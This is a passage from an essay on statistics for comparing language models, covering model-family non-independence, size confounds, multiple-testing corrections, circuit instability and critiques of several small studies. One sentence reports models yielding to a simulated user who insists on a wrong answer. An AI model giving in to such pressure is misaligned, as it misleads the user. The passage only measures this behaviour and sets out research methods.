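The two columns rank the families identically, which gives an exact p-value of 0.017. But BLOOM and XGLM differ by only 0.009 on ILO, and if they swapped ranks, the p-value would be 0.083. The relation between families is probably real, but the families also differ in many other ways, including the amount, quality and languages of their training data.

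### Size within families

Holmström and colleagues controlled for size in one analysis and for family in another, but not for both at once. This matters because ILO rises with every step up in size within BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3. Shuffling within those families can't distinguish the effect of ILO from that of size. Using the published scores, the Spearman correlations within each family are:

| Correlation | BLOOM | OPT | Qwen3 | XGLM |
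|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO and transfer | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Size and transfer | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Parameter count predicts transfer as well as ILO does in three of the four model families. XGLM is the only family where their predictions differ, and there parameter count predicts transfer much better.

We can control for both family and size by subtracting each family's average from its members' ILO, transfer score and log size, then calculating the partial correlation between ILO and transfer, controlling for size. Within families, ILO correlates with transfer at 0.61 and with size at 0.64, while size correlates with transfer at 0.93. Controlling for size reduces the correlation between ILO and transfer to about 0.05, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.45 to 0.53.

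The correlation stayed at 0.84 after the study controlled for size because the study pooled the families, and differences between families obscure the effect of size. The smallest BLOOM and Qwen3 models have almost the same number of parameters, but BLOOM was trained on 350 billion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. Controlling for parameter count ignores this difference. Across all 21 models, size correlates with transfer at only about 0.69, so controlling for it changes the correlation less.

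The largest XGLM model, with 7.5 billion parameters, has the lowest ILO in its family but the best transfer. Further training on the five tasks raised its ILO by 0.18 to 0.29, while the median change across the study was 0.02. The researchers measured transfer after this training, so the original ILO may describe the tested models poorly. But leaving this model out only raises the partial correlation to about 0.10. These data give good evidence that ILO and transfer vary together, but almost none that they would among models of the same family and size.

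Holmström and colleagues also compared languages within a single model, which holds family and size fixed. In 20 of the 21 models, languages that mixed more with others, as measured by ILO, tended to transfer better, with a median correlation of 0.68. ANC was also positive in 20 models, with a median of 0.77, so this analysis doesn't favour ILO over ANC. A language with more training text could mix better and transfer better for that reason alone, and detailed figures per language are public only for BLOOM. The languages are also related to one another (French, Spanish and Portuguese are all Romance languages), so Galton's problem applies here too.

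### When controlling for size removes a real effect

A mechanism can be important even if its partial correlation with copying, controlling for model size, is low. Larger models might copy better because they have room for more previous-token heads, and those heads do the copying. In that case, size affects copying through the mechanism, so holding size fixed removes most of the variation that the mechanism produces.

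The invented correlations of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.85 fit this explanation and the explanation that size is a confound equally well. Suppose that copying depends only on the strength of a shared mechanism, and that this strength correlates with size at 0.98. Head count is an imperfect measure of the strength and correlates with it at 0.87. Accuracy also correlates with the strength at 0.87, because other influences add noise. Head count and accuracy then correlate at 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75, and each correlates with size at 0.87 × 0.98, or about 0.85. The partial correlation between head count and accuracy, controlling for size, is again 0.10, even though copying depends on the mechanism. It is this low because size tracks the mechanism's strength more closely than head count does.

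The same could be true of ILO. If larger models transfer better because they mix languages more, the 0.05 figure greatly understates the importance of mixing. No analysis of these correlations can settle whether they do. That would require models of the same size that differ in how much they mix languages, or an experiment that changes the mixing directly. Holmström and colleagues suggest training models with matched architectures on different data mixtures.

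It is therefore best to report the correlation both with and without controlling for size. A large gap between the two means size is involved, but does not show whether size is a confound or part of the explanation.

### Corrections for related models

Linguists long dealt with Galton's problem by sampling, for example by choosing one language from each family. For language models, this would mean keeping one model per family or averaging each family. Macklin-Cordes and Round object that such samples discard most of the data and still aren't truly independent, since families may have undiscovered older connections. The mixture of OPT, Pythia and Falcon models in the reconstructed tree suggests that model families from different developers may also be connected.

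Other methods keep every model but make stronger assumptions:

| Method | Main assumption | Problem with few families |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within families | Members of a family are interchangeable if there is no relation | One family can decide the result |
| Mixed-effects model | Family baselines follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to the predictor | The spread of baselines is poorly estimated |
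| Phylogenetic contrasts | The family tree is known and properties drift randomly along it | Few comparisons involve different families |

Shuffling within families has the advantage of making no assumption about how families differ. But models of different sizes aren't interchangeable if size affects both properties, as the ILO result shows. The test also can't use families with a single member, such as SmolLM3.

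A mixed-effects model is a regression that gives each family its own baseline and estimates how widely the baselines vary. It can include size as another predictor, and it uses differences both within and between families. Its basic form assumes that a family's baseline is unrelated to its values of the main predictor. That assumption fails in the multilingual study, where the families with the best transfer also have the highest ILO. The model would then blend a strong relation between families with a weak one within them, unless the researcher estimates the two separately.

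Felsenstein's solution is to use phylogenetic contrasts. Suppose developers make models A and B by further training of one base model, and C and D by further training of another. A and B inherited the same things from their base, so any difference between them arose after they split, independently of C and D. The researcher calculates the difference between A and B, the difference between C and D, and the difference between the two pairs' averages, then divides each by the amount of change expected in the time it had to arise. The researcher then checks whether differences in head count go with differences in copying accuracy. Four models give three independent contrasts, and 21 models give 20.

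The calculation requires a tree and a rule for how properties change along it. Felsenstein assumed Brownian motion, in which a property drifts up or down at random and its variance grows in proportion to time. Neither the tree nor this rule fits language models well. A developer can change the training data all at once, and the five sizes of BLOOM don't descend from one another. Developers also train models on text produced by other developers' models, which connects separate branches of the tree, as borrowing does between languages.

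Macklin-Cordes and Round reply to similar worries in linguistics that nobody can avoid choosing a tree. An ordinary correlation implicitly assumes a star-shaped tree, in which every language is equally unrelated to every other, and even a rough tree is usually closer to the truth. This is a good reason to try the method as a check, but not to trust a single result. For yes-or-no properties, such as whether a model contains a certain circuit, the correction can introduce bias. *Non-independence in Statistical Tests for Discrete Cross-species Data* (Grafen and Ridley, 1997) gives a simple three-species case in which two unrelated properties appeared negatively associated 14 times out of 25. An unbiased method would give equal numbers of positive and negative results.

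None of these methods can make up for having too few families, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least about five. A mixed-effects model estimates the spread of family baselines from one number per family. With five families, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with three, 0.5 to 6.3 times. Of the 20 independent contrasts among 21 models in five families, only four compare different families. Shuffling within families still gives a valid p-value for the families tested, but two or three families are weak support for a claim about language models in general. Lin advises researchers with few clusters to use bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead of conventional cluster-robust standard errors, and to report the number of clusters and the ICC.

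A simpler check comes from the linguist Matthew Dryer, as described by Macklin-Cordes and Round. He divided the world's languages into five large areas and accepted a pattern as significant only if it held in all five. The same check on model families requires no tree and no estimate of variance. If there were no relation, the correlation would have the predicted sign in all of five independent families about 3% of the time, and in all of four about 6%. In the multilingual study, four families had enough members to test, and ILO had the predicted sign in three of them.

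## What happens when many layers, measures and tasks are tested?

The multilingual study reported results for all four measures it compared, so readers can see that ILO was the best of the four. If the paper had reported only ILO, the correlation of 0.90 would have looked just as strong but deserved less trust, because the highest of several correlations is usually high partly by luck.

Most studies involve far more than four options. Suppose a researcher has ten models and wants to know whether those whose representations resemble a strong reference model's are better at copying text. The researcher has to make at least six choices:

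| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Any of 32 | 32 |
| Token position | Last token, or average over the prompt | 2 |
| Similarity measure | CKA, Procrustes, RSA or neighbour overlap | 4 |
| Prompt set | Stories, code or web text | 3 |
| Models | All ten, or all but the smallest | 2 |
| Outcome | Accuracy, or probability of the right token | 2 |

These combine into 3,072 possible correlations, all from the same ten models. If similarity had nothing to do with copying, about 5% of them, or 154, would still be significant at the 0.05 level.

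When the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing 32 layers with four measures makes 128 tests, which would produce 128 × 0.05 = 6.4 false positives on average if every null hypothesis were true.

That average is the same whether or not the tests are independent, but neighbouring layers resemble each other, so false positives tend to come in runs. One study may have none and another may have twenty. Significant correlations at every layer from 14 to 20 may therefore be a single coincidence rather than seven separate confirmations.

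### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose the researcher runs only ten tests and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05. The three standard corrections compare each p-value with a stricter limit:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
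| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the resulting limit, 0.005, to every p-value. Two results pass.

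Holm's method starts with the same limit but relaxes it each time a p-value passes. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10. If it passes and the effect is real, at most nine true null hypotheses remain, so the limit for the second smallest is 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 for the third, and so on until a p-value fails. Here the fourth fails, so three results pass. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never accepts fewer results, so it is nearly always the better choice.

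The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05/10 by its rank, counting from the smallest. The researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here the fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so five results count, including the fourth, which missed its own limit. The rationale is that a cutoff of 0.025, the fifth p-value's limit, would let through at most 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 false positives on average, which is 5% of the five results accepted.

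Bonferroni and Holm keep the probability of any false positives in the whole list at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the accepted results. Its standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. The guarantee applies to the average over many studies, so the share among the five results in this study could be higher. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a researcher who wants a list of layers to investigate further, but Holm is the better choice if a paper's conclusion depends on one significant result.

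Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. Of the sixteen tests for its main claims, seven were significant before correction and six after Holm correction.

Sometimes no correlation remains significant after correction for multiple tests. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested whether models do better on tasks whose text resembles their training data. Six measures of resemblance and five model set-ups gave 30 correlations, with each task as a data point. The strongest was −0.67, but its p-value of 0.005 was above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/30, or 0.0017. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections would also have left none of the 30 significant. Only two of the p-values were below 0.05,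 when chance alone would produce 1.5 on average, and both came from the same measure and the same model. Yauney and colleagues acknowledged that the correction reduced their statistical power, and did not claim to have disproved the idea.

### Too few models to pass any correction

With very few models, a rank test may not be able to reach significance after correction for multiple tests, whatever the data. Even a perfect rank correlation over five models has a p-value of 0.017. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.0125, so a researcher who runs four or more tests on five models can't get a significant result.

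| Models | Smallest exact p-value | Most tests that Bonferroni allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/24 = 0.083 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/120 = 0.017 | 3 |
| 6 | 2/720 = 0.0028 | 18 |
| 7 | 2/5,040 = 0.0004 | 126 |
| 8 | 2/40,320 = 0.00005 | 1,008 |

Seven models are slightly too few for any result to be significant after a Bonferroni correction across 32 layers and four measures. Holm's method doesn't help, because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's. Benjamini–Hochberg can find significant results with five models, but only if at least a third of the tests show a perfect rank correlation.

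The p-value of a Pearson correlation can be arbitrarily small, even with few models. But a very small p-value from five models relies on the assumption that the properties are normally distributed far into the tails, which nobody can check with five data points. Correcting for multiple tests also greatly reduces power. With 12 models, the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.58 for a single test to about 0.86 for 128 tests, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 drops from about 74% to below 20%.

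A permutation test on the best result is less conservative because layers that rank the models identically count as a single test. It works like the calibration of best-layer scores by Gröger and colleagues, except that the researcher shuffles the accuracy scores among the models instead of shuffling inputs, and keeps the strongest of the 128 correlations each time. If the best correlation over five models is perfect, the p-value is 2/120 times the number of different rankings among the 128 tests, counting a ranking and its reverse as one. The p-value therefore stays at or below 0.05 with up to three different rankings, however many layers share them.

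### Analyses that readers never see

All these corrections depend on the number of tests run, which readers can't know if the paper reports only one. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent analyses on ten models and publishes the best. Even if none of the variables are related, the published correlation will typically be about 0.67, which is above the 0.63 needed for significance in a single test.

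This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher may try layer 16, find nothing, reason that copying probably happens later in the network, and stop at layer 22 when a correlation appears. Each step seems sensible, and the researcher can easily come to believe that they had planned to test layer 22 from the start. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) discusses this practice, usually called hypothesizing after results are known, and notes that it leads to overconfidence whether or not it is intentional.

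The choices in the table can easily change a conclusion about convergence between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the rise in similarity reported for the Platonic hypothesis appeared with neighbour overlap, but that the original study found only a very weak trend with CKA. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the correlation between similarity and performance depended on the inputs and returned when the image captions were clean and informative enough.

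In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how similarity to vision models changed with size among the BLOOMZ language models, using one layer halfway through each model. When they clipped extreme activations and then scaled each representation to the same length, as the original study had, the correlation with size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When they scaled without clipping, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92, though either pair of results would look convincing if reported alone.

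The choice of layer had a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the best CKA score over all layer pairs, the size trend disappeared, reversed or shrank sharply in three of four model families. At a fixed layer, either the middle or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four. This weakens the earlier evidence that convergence on CKA was mostly an artefact, although it doesn't show that the trend is real. Two of the families had only three sizes each, so the exact p-value for either family couldn't be below 1/6.

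### One model and 7,561 circuits

Researchers face similar choices even before they compare models, when they look for the circuit behind a behaviour in just one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small, an old model often used to try out circuit methods. The behaviour was completing sentences like "Ann and Tom left, and Tom gave the keys to" with the other person's name.

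Mahale varied seven settings: the formula for scoring connections, the method of disabling them, the altered prompts used for comparison, the measure of success, the rule for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One scoring formula crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the size rule.

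A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers and how many components it included. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a large set of components mostly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it depends on a small set mostly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

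The 73.2% figure partly reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the claims differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the methods do detect some signal. But the 27% is an average that includes the largest circuits, which all led to the same claim. For sizes between 10 and 2,000 connections, the claims differed 34% to 58% of the time. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential of the seven settings, only reduced the overall 73.2% to 59.4%.

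The study covers one model and one task, and it weights every combination of settings equally, although experts would probably prefer some to others. It still complicates cross-model claims, because if a researcher finds an early-layer circuit in model A and a late-layer circuit in model B, the difference may come from the settings. Using the same settings for both models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a size rule that suits A may not suit B.

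### How noise in each model's score weakens the correlation

Even with fixed settings, the circuit a researcher finds depends on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of a small Llama model. Circuit methods usually score a connection by replacing its value with the one it has on an altered prompt and measuring how much the output changes. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the average score. With a faster approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

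The researchers then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. On average, two circuits from the same model shared 56% of their combined connections. Two circuits of 20 connections with this overlap would share about 14. Fresh prompts from the same generator gave a higher overlap of 79%, so the amount of instability depends on the test. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap further. For one Llama model and one task, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 7%, though on a grammar task it never fell below 53%. Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 80% under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

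When a researcher uses such a circuit to score each model, the instability becomes measurement noise. Suppose prompt choice adds as much variance to the scores as real differences between models do. Two measurements of the same models with fresh prompts would then correlate at only 0.5. If copying accuracy has a higher reliability of 0.9, the earlier formula for measurement noise gives an expected correlation of about 0.47 when the true correlation is 0.7, and the power of a ten-model study falls to about 27%. Averaging each score over four independent prompt sets cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the reliability to 0.8 and the expected correlation to 0.59.

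Noise and testing many layers, measures and tasks are worse together than either is alone. With noise, the real relation appears as a correlation of about 0.47, while the strongest of 20 chance correlations is typically 0.67. A researcher who picks the strongest correlation will therefore often pick a chance result over the real one.

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove errors that come from the settings. The correlation doesn't change if a method overestimates the score by the same amount in every model, but overestimating it in only one family can create a correlation between families that looks like evidence for a shared mechanism.

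### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders lead to the most tests because they can have tens of thousands of features. A researcher who correlates each feature with a property such as sentiment will find many significant results by chance. The features also correlate with each other, so one may seem related to sentiment only because it tends to be active at the same time as another feature that is.

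Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called model-X knockoffs to this problem. He took an autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of a very small Pythia model, and recorded its activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He kept the 512 most active features. The method then works as follows:

1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy, the knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other as the real features have, but the program creates them without using the sentiment labels.
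2. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight in the classifier from the size of the real feature's weight.
4. Choose a cutoff and accept every feature whose difference is above it.

A feature that adds no information about sentiment is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score below their knockoffs by more than the cutoff therefore estimates how many uninformative features score above theirs by that much. Enkhbayar chose the lowest cutoff at which this estimate, plus one, was at most 10% of the number of accepted features. The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed, so at most 11 can have scored below their knockoffs by that margin.

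The method guarantees that, on average over repeated studies, at most 10% of the accepted features are false discoveries, but only if the knockoffs match the real features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, although autoencoder features are far from Gaussian because they are zero most of the time and never negative. Enkhbayar writes elsewhere in the paper that the method doesn't assume normality, but this way of making knockoffs does, so the 10% is at best approximate.

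The result also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of features are noise. A feature can be rejected because the sample is too small or because another feature carries the same information. The accepted features predict sentiment, but showing that the model uses them would require an intervention, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. The method still handles correlated features better than testing them one at a time, and it could help researchers choose which features to compare between models.

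### Does correction hide real effects?

The usual objection to correction is that it discards real effects. The power figures above show that this is a serious problem, and a correlation of 0.86 is too strict a requirement for every promising idea in a field with few models. But an uncorrected search mixes real effects with false ones and gives no way to tell them apart.

Most statisticians answer by separating exploration from confirmation. A researcher who is exploring can search all 3,072 analyses without correction, provided the paper says so and presents the result as a hypothesis. Confirmatory work needs no correction because the researcher runs only one analysis, chosen beforehand, on data not used to choose it.

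A claim about models in general has to be tested on new models. Repeating the chosen analysis on the same ten models with new prompts shows only that the result wasn't due to the original prompts. The held-out models should also come from different families, because a new size of Qwen will probably resemble the sizes already tested.

Splitting an existing sample into one part for exploration and another for testing is of limited use when the sample is small and there are many analyses. Suppose a researcher explores on ten models and keeps another ten for the test. If one of 128 independent analyses has a true correlation of 0.7 and the rest have none, the largest of the 127 chance correlations will typically be 0.80, so the researcher will usually choose the wrong analysis to test. Reducing the number of analyses first works better, for example by averaging each measure over the middle layers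 or choosing the layer for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

Preregistration helps readers distinguish confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. Before seeing the data, the researcher publishes a dated plan that fixes the hypothesis, the analysis and the rule for interpreting the result. But data from language models are always available, so a researcher can run an analysis on Pythia before preregistering it. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires researchers to disclose which models and how many prompt versions they tried before preregistering.

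Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stronger safeguard in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher preregisters the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no true effect, using 11 prompt set-ups and 20 models. In one task, models judged which of two daily food diaries had fewer calories, and should have answered "the second day" 50% of the time. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the rate reached 53%. Of 44 hacks, 32 (73%) failed on the next model. In the other task, 17 of 23 failed.

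The 73% is less impressive given that about 69% of lucky hacks would fail on the next model anyway, since a model that guessed on 100 diary pairs would reach 53% only about 31% of the time. But a confirmatory test is meant to filter out luck, and real effects that Thomas and colleagues added to the data were about as easy to detect on the next model as on the original one.

The average wait for an eligible model was two weeks. The wait would be much longer for a cross-model correlation, which needs several new models with weights that researchers can inspect.

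Preregistration also makes failed predictions harder to leave out. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibration would lower the CKA trend in the Pythia family by at least 0.10, and reported that it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. Mahale wrote two abstracts before running the main analysis, one for each possible outcome. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values inside language models, labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, post hoc or pilot. Researchers still disagree about how well preregistration suits exploratory work, as *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes. Such labels are a reasonable compromise, because researchers can still explore and readers can see which p-values they can accept as reported.

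## How strong is the evidence in recent studies of a dozen models or fewer?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 illustrate these problems. Each compares between three and 14 models and publishes enough numbers for readers to check parts of its analysis. The four aren't a survey of the field, so they can't show how common their strengths and weaknesses are.

### Emotions in twelve small models

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, asked whether language models arrange emotions in the same way. The sample was Gemma-3 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base version trained only to predict text and an instruct version trained further to follow instructions.

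Each model read short passages about people in 21 emotional states, one of them neutral. Jeong averaged the activations for each state, subtracted the average over all 21, and measured the similarity between each pair of resulting patterns, which gave 210 similarities per model. Jeong then used RSA with Spearman correlations to compare the models.

Among the five instruct models other than Gemma, the ten pairwise correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. Each data point is a pair of emotions, and many pairs share an emotion, so the points aren't independent. Jeong acknowledges this and declines to rely on a p-value, although one chart's title includes a p-value of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹. Shuffling the emotion labels would be a valid test, and correlations this high would almost certainly pass it.

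The source of the similarity is less clear. All the models read the same passages, and passages about sad and gloomy people probably share many words, but the study didn't include untrained networks as a control. Gemma's base version read the same passages and correlated with the other models at only 0.17 to 0.25, which suggests that the text alone isn't enough to produce the similarity. But its activations are so distorted that Jeong considers comparisons with it unreliable.

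The study is careful about measurement. Jeong used one script and one numerical precision for all 12 models, and checked on one of them that two software tools extract practically identical vectors. The most useful part is a test of how much the method matters within a single model. When the emotion patterns came from text the model wrote instead of passages it read, the two arrangements correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral and 0.36 in Llama 3.1. Changing eight settings of the writing method, such as the layer and the number of samples, gave correlations of 0.02 and 0.03. (The paper describes one condition in that last comparison inconsistently, once as 16-bit and once as 8-bit, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.)

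Two different models measured with the same method therefore look far more alike than one model measured with two methods. The similarity holds for these passages and this method, but another method might not show it.

Jeong also compared two models that behave differently when a simulated user keeps insisting on a wrong answer. Qwen gave in on eight of ten questions and Llama 3.2 on two, yet their emotion patterns correlated at 0.81. Jeong infers that the difference in behaviour arises elsewhere in the network, but notes that this is a single pair of models. The inference is plausible, but a correlation over 210 similarities could also be this high if the emotion patterns differed in the one respect that matters for giving in.

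### Does emotion geometry change with model size?

Only the study's claim about size uses each model as a data point. Jeong measured anisotropy, the average similarity of a model's activations for 20 unrelated neutral sentences, which is near 1 when all the activations point in almost the same direction. Jeong also measured the spread (standard deviation) of the 210 emotion similarities. Across the 12 models, the Spearman correlation with parameter count was −0.82 for anisotropy and −0.89 for spread. Two further tests gave correlations of −0.88 between anisotropy and layer width, and −0.48 between parameter count and the depth of the chosen layer. The paper reports uncorrected p-values but also gives the Bonferroni threshold for four tests, 0.0125.

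The base and instruct versions of a model have the same size and, except for Gemma, nearly the same anisotropy and spread. Twelve models therefore provide little more information than six. The published values for each model allow a recalculation with one average per pair and exact p-values:

| Correlation with parameter count | 12 models, as published | Six pairs | Five pairs, without Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
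| Anisotropy | −0.82 (p = 0.001) | −0.83 (p = 0.058) | −0.70 (p = 0.23) |
| Spread of emotion similarities | −0.89 (p = 0.0001) | −0.94 (p = 0.017) | −0.90 (p = 0.083) |

With six pairs, both correlations are at least as strong as before, but neither passes the Bonferroni threshold. The 95% interval for the anisotropy correlation runs from about −0.05 to −0.98. The pairs also provide fewer than six independent observations, because two of them are Llama models.

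Neither trend is significant without Gemma, which is the smallest model and has the highest values on both measures, although with five pairs only a perfect ranking could be significant. Jeong excluded Gemma's base version from the similarity claim as unreliable but kept it in the size trend. Its activations become numerically unstable from about layer 12 in 16-bit precision, and Jeong says a rerun at higher precision would be needed to tell how much of its anisotropy is real.

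The paper's interpretation of the spread also contradicts how the spread is defined. According to the paper, a high spread means a model distinguishes emotions well, and larger models distinguish them better. But the spread falls as models grow, and the highest value, 0.333, belongs to the Gemma base model that the paper describes as barely distinguishing emotions. The numbers may well be right, but they don't support the conclusion that larger models distinguish emotions better.

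### Human personality structure in 14 model variants

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, report a cross-model correlation between internal structure and behaviour. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on topics such as empathy, loneliness and personality. Each model was given one student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the others. The researchers compared how strongly 16 traits correlated in the model's answers and in the students' own. A slope of 1 in this comparison means that the model's correlations are as strong as the students'. The largest instruct model had a slope of 1.53, so its correlations were considerably stronger.

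For each trait, the researchers wrote prompts describing people with the highest and lowest possible scores, and took the difference in average activations between the two as the trait's direction. They then correlated the similarities among the 16 directions with the students' trait correlations. This correlation is the model's geometry score, which is high if traits that go together in people have similar directions in the model.

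Hsu and colleagues found that the geometry score correlated with the behavioural slope at *r* = 0.68 (p = 0.008) across 14 variants, which are the base and instruct versions of seven models from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If all 14 were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.23 to 0.89. The researchers got a similar interval, 0.19 to 0.87, by resampling the variants. If each base and instruct pair counted as one data point, the interval would be −0.15 to 0.95. That is probably too wide, since the two versions of a model can differ greatly. Qwen 14B, for example, scores 0.13 on geometry as a base model and 0.66 as an instruct model. The researchers also point out that no interval from two families covers the uncertainty about other families.

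The correlation also depends heavily on three variants. Llama 8B Instruct, Qwen 7B Instruct and Qwen 14B Instruct have geometry scores of 0.37, 0.42 and 0.66, while the other 11 are near zero. The analysis therefore comes close to comparing three large instruct models with the rest. Leaving out any one variant gives correlations between 0.58 and 0.74, but this check can't reveal dependence on the three as a group, because at least two of them always remain. Some of the near-zero scores may also be measurement failures, since Hsu and colleagues warn that the directions are unreliable in small models.

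Controlling for model size leaves the correlation at 0.69, which seems to rule out size as the explanation. Controlling for instruct training as well lowers it to 0.55, with an interval of about −0.04 to 0.85 even assuming all 14 variants are independent. The correlation is 0.90 among the seven instruct models and 0.17 among the seven base models.

Among the seven instruct models, where the relation between geometry and behaviour is strongest, geometry predicts behaviour no better than size does. In the published figures, the behavioural slope correlates at 0.90 with geometry and at 0.92 with the logarithm of parameter count. Controlling for size has little effect across all 14 variants because the base models have almost no measured geometry at any size, which weakens the overall link between size and geometry.

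### An artificial data set with a known answer

Hsu and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of nine of the variants to predict the students' answers. In all nine, correlations between the probes' predictions exaggerated the human correlations, with slopes from 1.38 to 1.77. This suggests that even small models, whose answers understate the human correlations, exaggerate them internally.

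To test this reading, the researchers used the human correlations to generate trait scores for 272 simulated people. They turned the scores into activation-like data with random weights, added noise, and applied the same kind of probe. The resulting slopes ranged from 1.03 to 1.56, where a perfect method would give 1, and were highest for the noisiest data. At least part of the exaggeration therefore comes from the probe.

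Hsu and colleagues then estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it. The adjusted slopes, which they call approximate, still correlated with behaviour at 0.88, compared with 0.91 before the correction. This is weaker support than it seems, because much of the 0.88 could come from the correction itself. The correction varied between models almost as much as the original slopes did (a range of 0.37 compared with 0.39), and its estimate of noise came from the reliability of the trait directions, which belong to a different analysis.

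They also write that their results do not show that the measured directions produce the models' answers. In an exploratory experiment, adding trait directions to Llama 8B Instruct changed its answers in a pattern resembling the human correlations (*r* = 0.28, p = 0.009), but the resemblance wasn't significant with directions found by the other method (*r* = 0.14, p = 0.22). Qwen 14B Base also exaggerates the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, although its geometry score is only 0.13. So a model can apparently show the behaviour without the structure, or at least without structure that this method detects.

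The study has other controls that the emotion study lacks. Accounting for similarities in the questionnaires' wording lowered the average geometry score only from 0.115 to 0.113. Shuffling which activations belonged to which student cut the probe slope in one model from 1.70 to 0.25. These results make it more likely that the models hold information about how human traits go together, but they don't make up for the small number of models. The paper also reports at least eight cross-model correlations, counting those with controls and within subgroups.

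### Predicting which steering vectors work

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often make one by averaging the activations for answers that show a trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't. Some vectors work much better than others. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for a statistic that predicts which vectors will work well. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the vector divided by the variance of the activations within the two groups of answers.

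The researchers tested six instruct models, two each from Qwen, Gemma and Llama, on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality and opinions, truthfulness, and safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and calculate the ratio, and the other half to measure steerability, which is how much the model's preference for the desired answer rises with each unit of the vector added. Overall, the ratio and steerability correlated at 0.76.

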